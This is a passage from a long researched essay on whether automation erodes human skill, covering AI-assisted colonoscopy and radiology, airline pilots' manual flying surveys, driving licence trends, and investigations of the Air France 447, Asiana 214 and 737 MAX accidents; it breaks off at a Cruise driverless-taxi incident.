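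Finding more small growths does not necessarily prevent more cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found invasive cancers more than twice as often in the group without AI, and also found more of the larger adenomas there. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, a doctor's overall detection rate could stay the same even as they became worse at finding the growths that matter most.

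### Juniors, seniors and the best performers

If these declines are real, they may not affect everyone equally. In Poland, the two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, of 8 and 12 percentage points. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. It would be worrying if the best performers lost the most, because hospitals would rely on them when the software failed. But Budzyń and colleagues warn that the two centres may just have had an unusually good first period, in which case their falls would reflect regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of radiologists.

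The Japanese results suggest the opposite. Okumura and colleagues divided doctors by whether their detection rate before AI was above or below 25 percent. In procedures without AI, the better group kept improving, while the weaker group showed no significant change.

The Norwegian study compares junior and senior doctors most directly. With AI, the less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5 percent of colonoscopies, up from 31.9 percent, while the experienced ones did not improve. After the AI was gone, the less experienced group's rate was 36.3 percent, but this may not mean they had learned from it. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so those with higher rates did most of the colonoscopies and raised the average. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each colonoscopy, there was almost no difference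 between the first and last phases.

That is mildly reassuring, although we learn little from it about the weakest juniors. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and we might expect juniors to improve in that time anyway. If AI had slowed their learning, the study might have shown no change instead of a decline.

Junior doctors did not always gain more from AI than senior ones. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the US Department of Veterans Affairs randomly chose which facilities would receive AI first. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that detection rose by about 4 points where doctors had AI, and that the benefit did not depend on their years of experience. The study did not test whether these doctors had become better or worse at working without AI.

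The largest recent study of this kind in radiology measured speed. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, where junior radiologists draft reports and senior colleagues review and finalise them. The researchers compared juniors' drafting times for chest scans, for which they had AI, with their times for other scans. By the second year, AI was saving about 2.7 minutes per chest report at one hospital. The other hospital, with only a year of data, showed no clear change. The effect did not vary significantly with the radiologists' seniority.

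Juniors may be drafting faster because they search the images less, which would reduce their practice, or simply because they type less, since the software also measures nodules and writes standard text. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone without AI. In their earlier work on the same system, nodule detection improved, with a modest early rise in false positives, and accuracy after senior review remained stable. But that work treated the seniors' reports as the right answers, and the seniors could also see the software's findings. If the AI misled a junior and a senior in the same way, their reports would agree and the study would miss the error.

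The Beijing arrangement depends on seniors who can correct a junior's draft. The current seniors could have learned to read scans before the software arrived, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants. We can't tell from these studies whether their successors will be as good, because nearly everyone studied learned the work before AI. The three radiologists were already senior, and the Polish endoscopists had decades of experience. The Japanese study excluded colonoscopies by novices. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and they worked through its first phase without AI. Liu and colleagues included only radiologists who had written reports before and after the software arrived, which left out anyone who joined later.

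None of this is evidence about never-skilling. To study it, researchers would have to follow some trainees who learn with AI from the start and others who learn without it, then test both groups unaided. Jason Dominitz, who led the Veterans Affairs study, has asked whether training with these devices will teach endoscopists to look for the green boxes on the screen instead of polyps. His organisation has since decided to buy the devices for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units, so soon few of its trainees will learn without them.

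## Surveys and records of who still practises

Most of the doctors in the clinic studies learned their work before AI arrived, and the pilots in the simulators came from a handful of airlines. Surveys and official records cover far more people but rarely test skill. They show what employers permit, what people say they do, or what people hold a licence for. These are still useful clues to skill, because recent practice predicted precise flying in the simulators better than career hours did, and pilots can't practise what their airline forbids.

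### Where airlines let pilots fly by hand

The largest of these surveys is reported in *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. In it, 5,650 pilots, 56 percent of them captains, answered at least some of 42 questions. When asked whether their airline's policy allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations, 36 percent of the 5,241 who answered said yes.

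The answers varied enormously by region. The percentages below come from the counts that IATA published.

| Region where the pilot is based | Pilots answering | Airline allows hand flying without limits | Pilots with more than 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% | 38% |
| North America | 222 | 55% | 57% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% | 34% |
| Africa | 195 | 38% | 37% |
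| North Asia | 111 | 31% | 44% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,020 | 29% | 42% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 67 | 25% | 28% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% | 50% |

The overall figure of 36 percent depends heavily on who took part. Without the Middle East and North Africa, which supplied a quarter of the answers, it would be 44 percent. IATA accepts that several regions, including North America, were underrepresented. Many pilots in a region may also work for the same few airlines, so the 13 percent for the Middle East and North Africa may reflect the policies of some large carriers more than the region as a whole.

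Pilots who said their airline allowed hand flying "without any limitations" probably meant that it was relaxed about hand flying. Nearly every airline has some limits, as IATA points out, and pilots must use the autopilot in much of the airspace where airliners cruise. Some airlines were much stricter. When IATA asked whether policy supported hand flying within specific limits, 372 pilots in the Middle East and North Africa said no. Only 172 pilots there had said their airline allowed it without limits, so at least 200 apparently thought their airline supported neither.

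Half of the pilots in that region had been flying commercially for more than 15 years, compared with 38 percent in Europe. A country or an airline can therefore have many veterans and still give them little chance to practise. One pilot told IATA about flying widebody aircraft by hand at the Brazilian airline Varig early in a long career, then having far fewer chances to do so during 12 years abroad under a more restrictive approach. If recent practice matters as much as the simulator tests suggest, such a pilot's skill depends more on the current employer than on the earlier career.

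Some of the regional difference may come from each region's mix of short-haul and long-haul fleets, since long-haul pilots land less often and were less precise in the simulator. IATA did not publish its regional results separately for short-haul and long-haul pilots.

Regions also differed in how much of the automation pilots could switch off. In Europe, 658 pilots said their airline let them turn off the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director together, and 450 ticked the option of turning off the autopilot. In the Middle East and North Africa, 87 ticked the option of turning off all three, and 725 ticked the autopilot option. Pilots could tick more than one answer, so these counts are not shares of each region's pilots. The regional difference matters because hand flying with the flight director on gives pilots less practice at the thinking part of the task.

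### What pilots do when they are allowed to

Pilots who are allowed to fly manually don't always do so. IATA asked pilots what share of their approaches they flew with various systems off. About 19 percent said they never flew one with the autopilot off. With the automatic throttle off as well, the figure was 44 percent, and with the flight director off too, 53 percent. So about half of the 3,113 pilots who answered the last question never practised the kind of raw-data approach that Haslbeck and colleagues tested. The question was loosely worded, though. Since 526 pilots said they flew every approach with the autopilot off, some may have counted any approach on which they disconnected it shortly before landing.

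Pilots also have few flights to practise on. About 46 percent flew fewer than five legs in a typical duty week. Two pilots normally share the landings, so many in this group would have landed at most about twice a week.

Pilots mostly choose easy conditions for hand flying. Asked when they would avoid it, they most often mentioned bad weather and poor visibility, followed by heavy traffic and tiredness. This is prudent on a flight with passengers, but it is the opposite of what Strayer's drivers did. A pilot who hand-flies often, but only in clear weather and light traffic, may be poorly prepared for an autopilot that disconnects in a storm.

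Few pilots practise hand flying at high altitude. Of 3,778 pilots, 168 reported recent hand flying in the cruise. Among those asked about training, 18 percent said it covered manual flying in that phase, compared with 95 percent for approaches and missed approaches. Nearly a third felt less competent at handling an aircraft at high speed and high altitude. This shortage of practice seems to affect almost the whole occupation, so an airline could not solve it by finding pilots from another region or an older generation.

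Some of the pressure against hand flying comes from airlines' safety monitoring. Airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data and flag flights that exceed set limits. This should help them find pilots who need training, but several pilots told IATA that managers used it to punish people. One wrote that the manuals appeared to encourage hand flying while the safety culture discouraged it. Another described many sackings over 15 years for minor deviations. These are individual complaints, and IATA did not count how many airlines punish pilots this way. Still, pilots most often ranked airline policies favouring automation as the main cause of declining manual skill (1,129 pilots), followed by lack of practice (762).

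Pilots who leave the automation on may still be confident flying without it. IATA asked pilots what they would do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot engaged, and 79 percent said they would keep the automation on until they had recovered. Almost all of them wanted to reduce their workload, and only 6 percent cited a lack of confidence in their manual flying. The King Air pilots who left Autoland in control could have had a similar reason.

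Two thirds of the pilots rated their manual flying as good or very good, and fewer than 4 percent called it weak or insufficient. IATA notes that instructors' grades from simulator sessions were lower. Yet pilots readily agree that the occupation as a whole is losing skill. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 80 percent of 151 respondents to a European survey said basic flying skills decline without hand flying. These opinions show that pilots have long worried about losing skill, but they don't identify which pilots have lost it.

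### Europe and the United States

IATA's figures conflict with a 2017 FlightGlobal account, which described Europe as more restrictive than the United States about hand flying. American regulators encouraged it on passenger flights when conditions were safe. European airlines preferred pilots to practise in simulators, because their flight data showed more unstable approaches and missed approaches when pilots hand-flew on passenger flights. FlightGlobal attributed part of this cultural difference to weather and crowded airspace, as the United States has more places like Oklahoma City, where a pilot can often hand-fly in clear skies with little traffic.

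But in IATA's survey, 57 percent of European pilots reported unrestricted hand flying, compared with 55 percent of North Americans. The survey included only 222 North Americans, so it could not reliably detect a small difference, but it should have shown a large gap like the one FlightGlobal described. The two accounts may differ because FlightGlobal mainly described the views of regulators and airline managers, while IATA asked pilots what their own company allowed. The Europeans who answered may also have come disproportionately from permissive airlines.

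The European airlines' reason for caution deserves some weight, because recorded flight data are better evidence than pilots' memories. Most of IATA's respondents did not blame hand flying for the unstable approaches they had experienced, and some blamed poor use of the automation, but IATA found their answers vague. More unstable approaches during hand flying could mean that practising on passenger flights is risky, that pilots have had too little practice, or both.

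In a notice about a planned survey, the US Federal Aviation Administration said it had found no other source of information on how the industry had responded to its recommendations on manual flying (FAA, 2020). It planned to survey the heads of operations, training and safety at airlines and charter companies. Their answers would show what airlines had done about policy and training, but managers may not know how often their pilots switch the automation off.

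### Newer surveys of airlines

Two surveys reported in 2025 asked airlines directly. One, from the Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, covered the Asia-Pacific region. Halldale's *APATS 2025 Keynote Urges Manual Flying Skills Training* (2025) reports that 76 percent of the airlines that responded said their procedures did not encourage manual flying. Among pilots, 23 percent practised it whenever possible and 20 percent practised it only in training. Halldale, which publishes news about aviation training, does not give the number of airlines or pilots surveyed. It also describes the 76 percent as having procedures that "discourage" manual flying, but an airline whose procedures don't mention manual flying could also truthfully have said that they did not encourage it.

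The Foundation surveyed pilots with a questionnaire it ran with IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. Pilots who care about hand flying may have been more likely to fill it in, so the true share who practise whenever possible could be below 23 percent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Project Activities 2024* (2024), the project mainly aimed to find out how far airlines had built flight path management into their training and procedures. It was not designed to measure how much practice each pilot gets.

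These figures look bleaker than IATA's for the same region. In IATA's survey, 77 percent of Asia-Pacific pilots said their airline allowed and supported hand flying within limits. Given several descriptions of their airline's policy, 485 pilots in the region chose one that encouraged hand flying when conditions permit, and 191 chose one that called for engaging the autopilot early and keeping it on as long as possible. Policies may have tightened since then, but the two surveys do not show a trend because they asked different questions and counted different things. The Foundation's figure comes from airlines, and a carrier with ten aircraft may count as much as one with two hundred, whereas IATA counted pilots.

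The other survey, by the training company IDT, reached heads of training, training managers and chief pilots around the world. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as 23 in one place and 22 in another. IDT's president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results, which he had prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Thirty percent of the airlines, about seven, admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. Seventeen percent, about four, trained manual flying only in simulators. All the European airlines said they used both simulators and passenger flights.

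All of the European airlines also said they knew how proficient their pilots were. Advani was sceptical because some of them relied on safety departments to monitor pilots, which he thought training departments should do. The survey covered so few airlines that a figure of 100 percent for Europe may rest on a handful of answers, but it agrees with IATA's larger survey, which also places Europe among the more permissive regions. An outsider would not have guessed this about either survey from FlightGlobal's account.

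Advani's most direct evidence about skill came from outside the survey. An analysis of flight data from one large non-European airline showed that 25 to 30 percent of its pilots began using the rudder heavily during the approach after disconnecting the autopilot. This was poor technique, though the landings were not necessarily bad. Advani also described a senior instructor and examiner who struggled to fly straight and level when asked to use a more basic control mode than usual. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the simulator finding that rank is a poor guide to hand-flying skill. The flight data are more promising because airlines already record how pilots fly and could use the recordings to find out who hand-flies, how often and how well, without asking anyone's opinion.

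Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group sponsored by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, found more broadly that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack fundamental hand-flying skills. The group attributed this to training and guidance that have not kept up with the technology. The phrase "many pilots" does not show whether the weakest are concentrated in particular regions, ranks or age groups.

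### Whether new pilots practise least

One airline respondent in Advani's survey said that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones, and asked how they would ever gain the right experience. If this is generally true, airlines could have younger pilots who never develop manual flying skills (never-skilling) as well as older pilots who lose them (deskilling).

Such a pattern is likely, partly because a first officer who wants to switch off the autopilot usually needs the captain to agree. Some captains told IATA that they avoided hand flying when paired with an inexperienced first officer, and one pilot had been reluctant to disengage the autopilot for fear of the captain's criticism. New pilots may also worry more about a flagged deviation because they have less established reputations. Other captains encourage first officers to hand-fly whenever the weather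 allows.

But the claim that new pilots practise least comes from one respondent's comment, not a measured rate. IATA asked pilots about their age, experience and recent hand flying, but did not publish a comparison of hand flying by age or experience. When pilots ranked the causes of declining manual skill, only 70 put first the category that included captains who won't let first officers practise. Captains therefore seem a much smaller obstacle than airline policy, but IATA did not separately report the rankings of first officers, who made up 44 percent of the sample.

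The landing records in *Flying the Needles* show that short-haul first officers, who had the shortest careers, landed far more often than long-haul captains, who had the longest. A junior pilot who lands often could still have less experience of hand-flying a whole approach, if the autopilot flew everything until the last few hundred feet. The generation that lands more often may therefore not be the one that does more voluntary practice.

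### Radiologists, and places without them

Counts of radiologists show where people could read scans without software, but not how many radiologists still do. Rich countries have roughly one radiologist for every ten thousand people, while some of the poorest have had only a few in the whole country. Within countries, radiologists tend to work in large cities and teaching hospitals.

AI enters very different workplaces, including some with no human expert. In tuberculosis screening, software often reads chest X-rays because no radiologist is available, a use the World Health Organization has accepted since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. If a clinic never had anyone to read X-rays, the software doesn't deskill anyone there. It might weaken the case for training radiologists, leading to never-skilling across a whole region, but this is speculation. The clinic's staff have little ability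 to correct a wrong reading from the image itself, but they can check it by sending a sputum sample to a laboratory.

In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram, and AI can replace one of them. How much practice each radiologist then gets depends on staffing. In a hypothetical programme, 20 radiologists double-read the mammograms of 100,000 women a year, or 10,000 readings each. If software takes over the second reading, 100,000 human readings remain. The programme could keep all 20 radiologists and give each half as much practice, or keep ten and give each as much as before. A census of radiologists would count twice as many people in the first case, even though the total number of human readings is the same.

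Software that clears normal mammograms by itself, as Vara's does, changes which mammograms radiologists still read. If a programme finds six cancers per 1,000 women and the software correctly clears 600 of the 1,000, radiologists will see six cancers in the remaining 400 examinations, or 15 per 1,000. A trainee would see cancers more often but far fewer plainly normal breasts, which may speed up some learning and leave the trainee less sure of what normal variation looks like.

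It is harder to find out whether trainees still read any scans unaided. A hospital can record that a trainee drafted a report, as the two Beijing hospitals did, without recording whether the trainee looked at the scan before the software marked it. The equivalent of IATA's question about approaches would be to ask how many scans a trainee reads each month before seeing any software output. Without an answer, it is only a guess that unaided skill will survive longest in hospitals that are slow to buy software, and those hospitals may also have fewer specialists to teach it.

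### Who drives, by income and place

Driving is the only one of the three fields in which most adults have the skill. In England, 74 percent of people aged 17 and over held a full driving licence in 2025 (79 percent of men and 69 percent of women), according to *NTS 2025* (2026), the factsheet from the government's National Travel Survey. A licence shows that someone once passed a test, or at least was once entitled to drive, so it is closer to a measure of career experience than of recent practice.

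Car use is a better guide to practice, and it depends strongly on income. In the survey's release on car ownership, also titled *NTS 2025* (2026), 44 percent of households in the poorest fifth had no car, compared with 17 percent in the richest fifth. In *NTS 2024*, 41 percent of adults in the poorest fifth were the main driver of a car, compared with 66 percent in the richest. Main drivers presumably drive regularly, so this is reasonable evidence that driving practice in England is concentrated among better-off people.

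Licence holding also varies by place. Transport Scotland's *Motor vehicles, traffic and driving* reports that 60 percent of adults in Scotland's large urban areas held a licence in 2024, compared with 86 percent in rural areas. The gap between men and women has narrowed since 1999, as the share of Scottish women with a licence rose from 51 percent to 67 percent while the share of men stayed fairly stable, at 75 percent.

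None of these differences results from automation. People in cities can take a bus, and people with little money may be unable to afford a car. Automation could later change the pattern in either direction. Better-off households tend to buy new cars, so they may be the first to let a car do most of the steering, while people with older cars still steer themselves. Hands-on driving could then shift toward lower-income households. But the travel survey does not record how much of each trip the driver steered, so there is no measurement of this yet.

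### An earlier automation: the gearbox

Britain's driving licences are a good record of who has shown that they can work a clutch and choose gears themselves, which an automatic car does for the driver. Someone who passes the driving test in an automatic may drive only automatics, and needs to pass another test to drive a manual.

The share of car driving tests taken in automatics rose from about 4 percent in 2007/08 to 29.4 percent in 2025/26, according to The AA's *Automatic driving tests hit record high as EV transition reshapes learner market* (2026). The shift has been faster among new cars. What Car?'s *Should you still learn to drive in a manual car?* reports that fewer than one in four newly registered cars had a manual gearbox when about three quarters of tests were still taken in one. In England in 2025, 59 percent of the cars people owned were manual, which falls between the shares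 for new cars and tests.

Learners still have practical reasons to learn in a manual car. Most cars they might borrow or buy second-hand are manual, and a manual licence also covers automatics. Teaching also changes slowly. The AA says about three quarters of instructors at its two driving schools teach in manual cars. The licence rule, the old cars and the instructors have kept manual driving common for years after most new cars stopped requiring it.

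Manual driving is declining more through never-skilling than through deskilling. Few people who learned on a manual will entirely forget how to drive one, but a growing share of new drivers will never learn. The difference between generations should widen as older drivers stop driving, and it will be easy to see in the records. Test figures are slightly less precise than they look, because one person can take several tests and some who pass in an automatic may later take a manual test.

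Losing the ability to change gear by hand matters little for safety, because a driver can notice that an automatic gearbox has failed without it, and can usually stop the car. Losing steering or hazard detection skills would matter more, because a driver may need them within seconds. Yet an ordinary licence does not show whether its holder learned in a car that kept its own lane. If never-skilling began to affect those abilities, the test statistics would have no separate category to show it.

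### Drivers and helpers in driverless taxis

In cities with driverless taxis, professional drivers may be the first to lose practice. Most other people there still drive their own cars or ride with someone who does. Professional drivers who lose work to driverless taxis may still drive privately, so they would lose some practice but not necessarily the skill. We can only guess how many have kept driving and how their skills have changed.

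The companies also create new jobs that use part of the old skill. Test drivers sit at the wheel of a car under development, watch how it drives and take over when necessary. They spend much of their time monitoring, so Bainbridge's warning applies to them too. Someone hired after years of ordinary driving brings skill that the job may do little to maintain.

Remote assistants help when a car in service meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane. They typically look through the car's cameras and advise it on what to do, while the car continues to steer and brake. This work is closer to case review than to takeover, because assistants practise judging traffic but not controlling a vehicle. A poor connection or a one-second delay could make remote steering dangerous even for an excellent driver.

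Some of the assistants who help Waymo's cars in American cities work in the Philippines. A driving licence from their own country would show that they can drive, but not that they know the American rules for school buses or four-way stops. For this job, familiarity with local roads may matter more than driving skill. An assistant may also see unusual situations from many cars in a single shift, and so be better placed than any one driver to notice mistakes the software keeps making, provided that the company records assistants' reports and sends them to its engineers.

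## Accidents and failures, and who found the cause

Flight recorders preserve what the crew did and said, so accident investigators can sometimes tell whether a particular pilot could cope with a particular situation, which surveys and licence records cannot show. Investigators also look at who could have found the weakness earlier, and why they didn't.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, gives the fullest account. The captain was resting and two copilots were flying when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had false speed readings for up to about a minute.

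The aircraft needed only small corrections, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. They needed to lower the nose but never did so for long enough. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began.

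Neither copilot had received in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, and had known the stall warning was coming. The BEA investigators wrote that "manual aeroplane handling cannot be improvised." They also thought that a better understanding of high-altitude flight would have helped the pilots foresee how quickly the climb would use up their speed.

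Other crews might not have done better. In earlier incidents, pilots who lost their airspeed readings had also tended to treat the stall warning as false. Nearly all of Casner's simulator pilots set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were false, and IATA's survey suggests that few pilots practise hand flying in the cruise.

The aircraft's design made recovery harder. Its computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but showed the pilots no message about it. The stall warning also cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data that triggered it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. A pilot with more recent practice could have been misled too.

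Airbus, Air France and the authorities, who were responsible for finding such weaknesses, knew before the crash that ice could block the probes, and Air France had fitted the first replacements the day before the flight. But they had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure for lost airspeed. They assumed that having a procedure reduced the risk, and none of the earlier incidents had taken an aircraft far off its path.

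State inspectors had also missed the copilots' weak hand flying. They carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France for some 350,000 flights. Crews knew what inspectors wanted to see, and some inspectors had limited professional experience. The best evidence about the pilots was inside the airline, where an internal safety report described the flying ability of some long-haul pilots, and of some who had joined straight from training, as poor. That fits the simulator tests in which long-haul pilots flew less precisely.

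After the crash, investigators lacked data more than expertise. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor. The investigators wrote in BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) that they had no hope of fully understanding the accident before then. Using the recordings, they compared the aircraft's movements with a simulation and confirmed that the aircraft had responded to the pilots' commands as designed. They still could not establish exactly what the flight director had shown the pilots, and recommended cameras to record the instrument panel.

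Some corrections were made before the flight recorders were recovered. Air France had replaced all its old-type probes by 11 June 2009, and that summer it added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flying and approaches to a stall. Airbus recommended similar training in September. The final report led to broader proposals, including training pilots to handle surprise and reviewing the stall warning's logic.

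The courts took much longer. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reported the court's finding that earlier action on known risks, including icing probes and inadequate pilot training, could have prevented the crash. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Investigators had explained the technical causes 14 years earlier, so a shortage of flying expertise cannot account for the delay.

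### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, and the crew was making a visual approach without the radio beam that normally shows the correct descent path.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the automatic throttle to a mode that no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet they were descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the appropriate 700 or so, and their speed was still falling. They should have broken off the approach then, but they didn't begin to until they were below 100 feet,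 when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the American accident investigation board, describes the pilot of Asiana Flight 214 as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He had never before flown such an approach in a 777 outside the simulator. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concludes that with more manual flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This is an expert judgement about one pilot, and nobody can test it.

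KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that the pilot told investigators he had been "very concerned" about the visual approach. At a hearing, Asiana's chief 777 pilot said he could not explain this concern, and pointed to the pilot's nearly 10,000 hours with the airline. Career hours did not predict how well the pilots Ebbatson studied flew by hand.

Better hand flying might have prevented the accident, but so might better monitoring. The other pilot at the controls, an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, may have had enough skill to land safely, but he did not step in soon enough. The pilot flying suggested that deference to this instructor had made him reluctant to break off the approach.

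NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* also lists as a contributing factor the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described well enough. Boeing disagreed, replying that the system had made more than 55 million safe landings possible, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. That record shows only that the system rarely causes an accident, so pilots may still not understand the mode that this crew misunderstood.

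The Asiana investigation took less than a year, compared with more than three for Air France 447. The pilots survived and gave interviews, and nobody had to search an ocean for the recorders. The NTSB asked Asiana for more manual flying, both in training and on passenger flights (*Safety Recommendation*, 2014). Asiana has since added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

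In both accidents, takeover failed and the audit that followed worked, because the investigators had recordings, simulations and a thorough knowledge of the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX: the crews or the aircraft

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. In each, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. People have argued since about whether the aircraft or the pilots were mainly to blame.

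Those who blame the pilots can point out that the failure closely resembled one for which every 737 pilot already had a procedure, which was to switch off the electric motors that move the stabiliser. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review of the aircraft's certification, told the US Senate that some pilots had known how to handle the failure, and mentioned the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed (*Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, 2019). Other pilots did not know how, even after the first accident had drawn attention to the problem. The Ethiopian crew also left the engines at takeoff thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating and became harder to control. The journalist and former pilot William Langewiesche argued in 2019 that fast-growing airlines in countries such as Indonesia had put poorly prepared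 pilots in the cockpit. On this view, pilots with a solid grounding in manual flying would have landed both aircraft safely.

The case against the design starts with the first two problems listed in the FAA (2021) review of the aircraft: MCAS relied on a single sensor, and it could reset and push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash. False readings from the sensor also set off other alarms, which made the problem hard to identify. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the stabiliser motors, as the procedure required, but could not then turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air. If a design depends on every crew diagnosing a problem quickly and correctly, some crew will eventually fail to do so.

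We can't tell from these flights whether pilots in some countries were worse prepared. MCAS is known to have activated on false sensor data on only three flights, all operated by these two airlines. One of the three, a Lion Air flight with an off-duty third pilot in the cockpit, landed safely. No American or European crew faced the same failure on a passenger flight, so we can't compare how they would have handled it. IATA found regional differences in airline policy, which make a difference in skill plausible but aren't evidence about these particular crews.

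Besides flying accurately by hand, the pilots also had to work out which of several warnings to believe, as Casner's pilots did with their false instruments, while software they knew little about kept counteracting their inputs. Better pilots might well have saved one or both aircraft, but the design is the stronger explanation for why two new airliners crashed within five months, because correcting it protects every crew, whatever their training. Hart described the problem as one of interaction between the aircraft and its pilots, and expected such problems to become more common as automation grows more complex.

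The FAA's first response to the MAX's design fault was, in effect, to ask pilots to take over more effectively. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves on its own. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after that.

### Certification work done by the manufacturer

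The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It delegates part of its certification work to the manufacturer, whose own employees check on the FAA's behalf that the design meets the rules. The MAX is therefore the closest real test of whether audits suffer when most of the relevant competence is inside the company being audited.

The panel Hart chaired, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. According to AIN (2019), it concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed the certification of MCAS, because it had only "limited involvement" and did not know enough about how the system worked. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that too few FAA specialists worked on the project. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf.

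Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then modified it during development to work at low speed as well. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this change as turning a fairly mild system into a much more aggressive one. Someone who knew only the early version would have had little reason to worry. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the JATR panel's finding that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system.

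This supports the idea that a regulator with little competence of its own audits badly, but the FAA had several problems at once. It lacked specialists and information, and the people checking the design worked for the company that wanted it approved. More specialists might not have helped if they were still not told about the later version of MCAS, and a full briefing might not have helped if officials could not see why the change mattered. Boeing's engineers knew the software best and missed the flaw too, so expertise without independence was not enough either.

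The rules were also partly to blame. The MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and regulators mainly had to examine the parts that had changed. The JATR team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with how the changes added up, how systems affected one another, or how pilots would respond. The guidance on how quickly pilots notice and react to failures also needed updating. A well-staffed regulator applying the same rules could have missed the problem.

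The case also doesn't prove that delegation is generally unsafe, since American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years under a system that relied on delegation. The panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable. Hart expected regulators to need it more, because they increasingly struggle to hire and keep leading specialists in fast-moving technologies. A regulator of AI would struggle at least as much.

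The panel shows that an outside body can acquire enough competence to audit such a system. It worked for about five months, met for four weeks in total, and spent two of those weeks going through certification documents held by Boeing. Hart said he was not an expert in certification. But the panel depended on Boeing's cooperation, and it already knew from two crashes where to look. The FAA's staff had to find the flaw among thousands of other design details, before anyone had been hurt.

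Hand-flying skill played a small part in this audit failure. The FAA needed software engineers, safety analysts and people who understood how pilots behave under stress. Test pilots could have contributed by testing the failure in a simulator, and a country with no skilled pilots would struggle to supply them. But even thousands of airline pilots skilled at hand-flying would not have helped the FAA find out what was in the software.

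### Driverless taxis in California

Almost every official who regulates driverless cars in California can presumably drive, but that skill did not help much in an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

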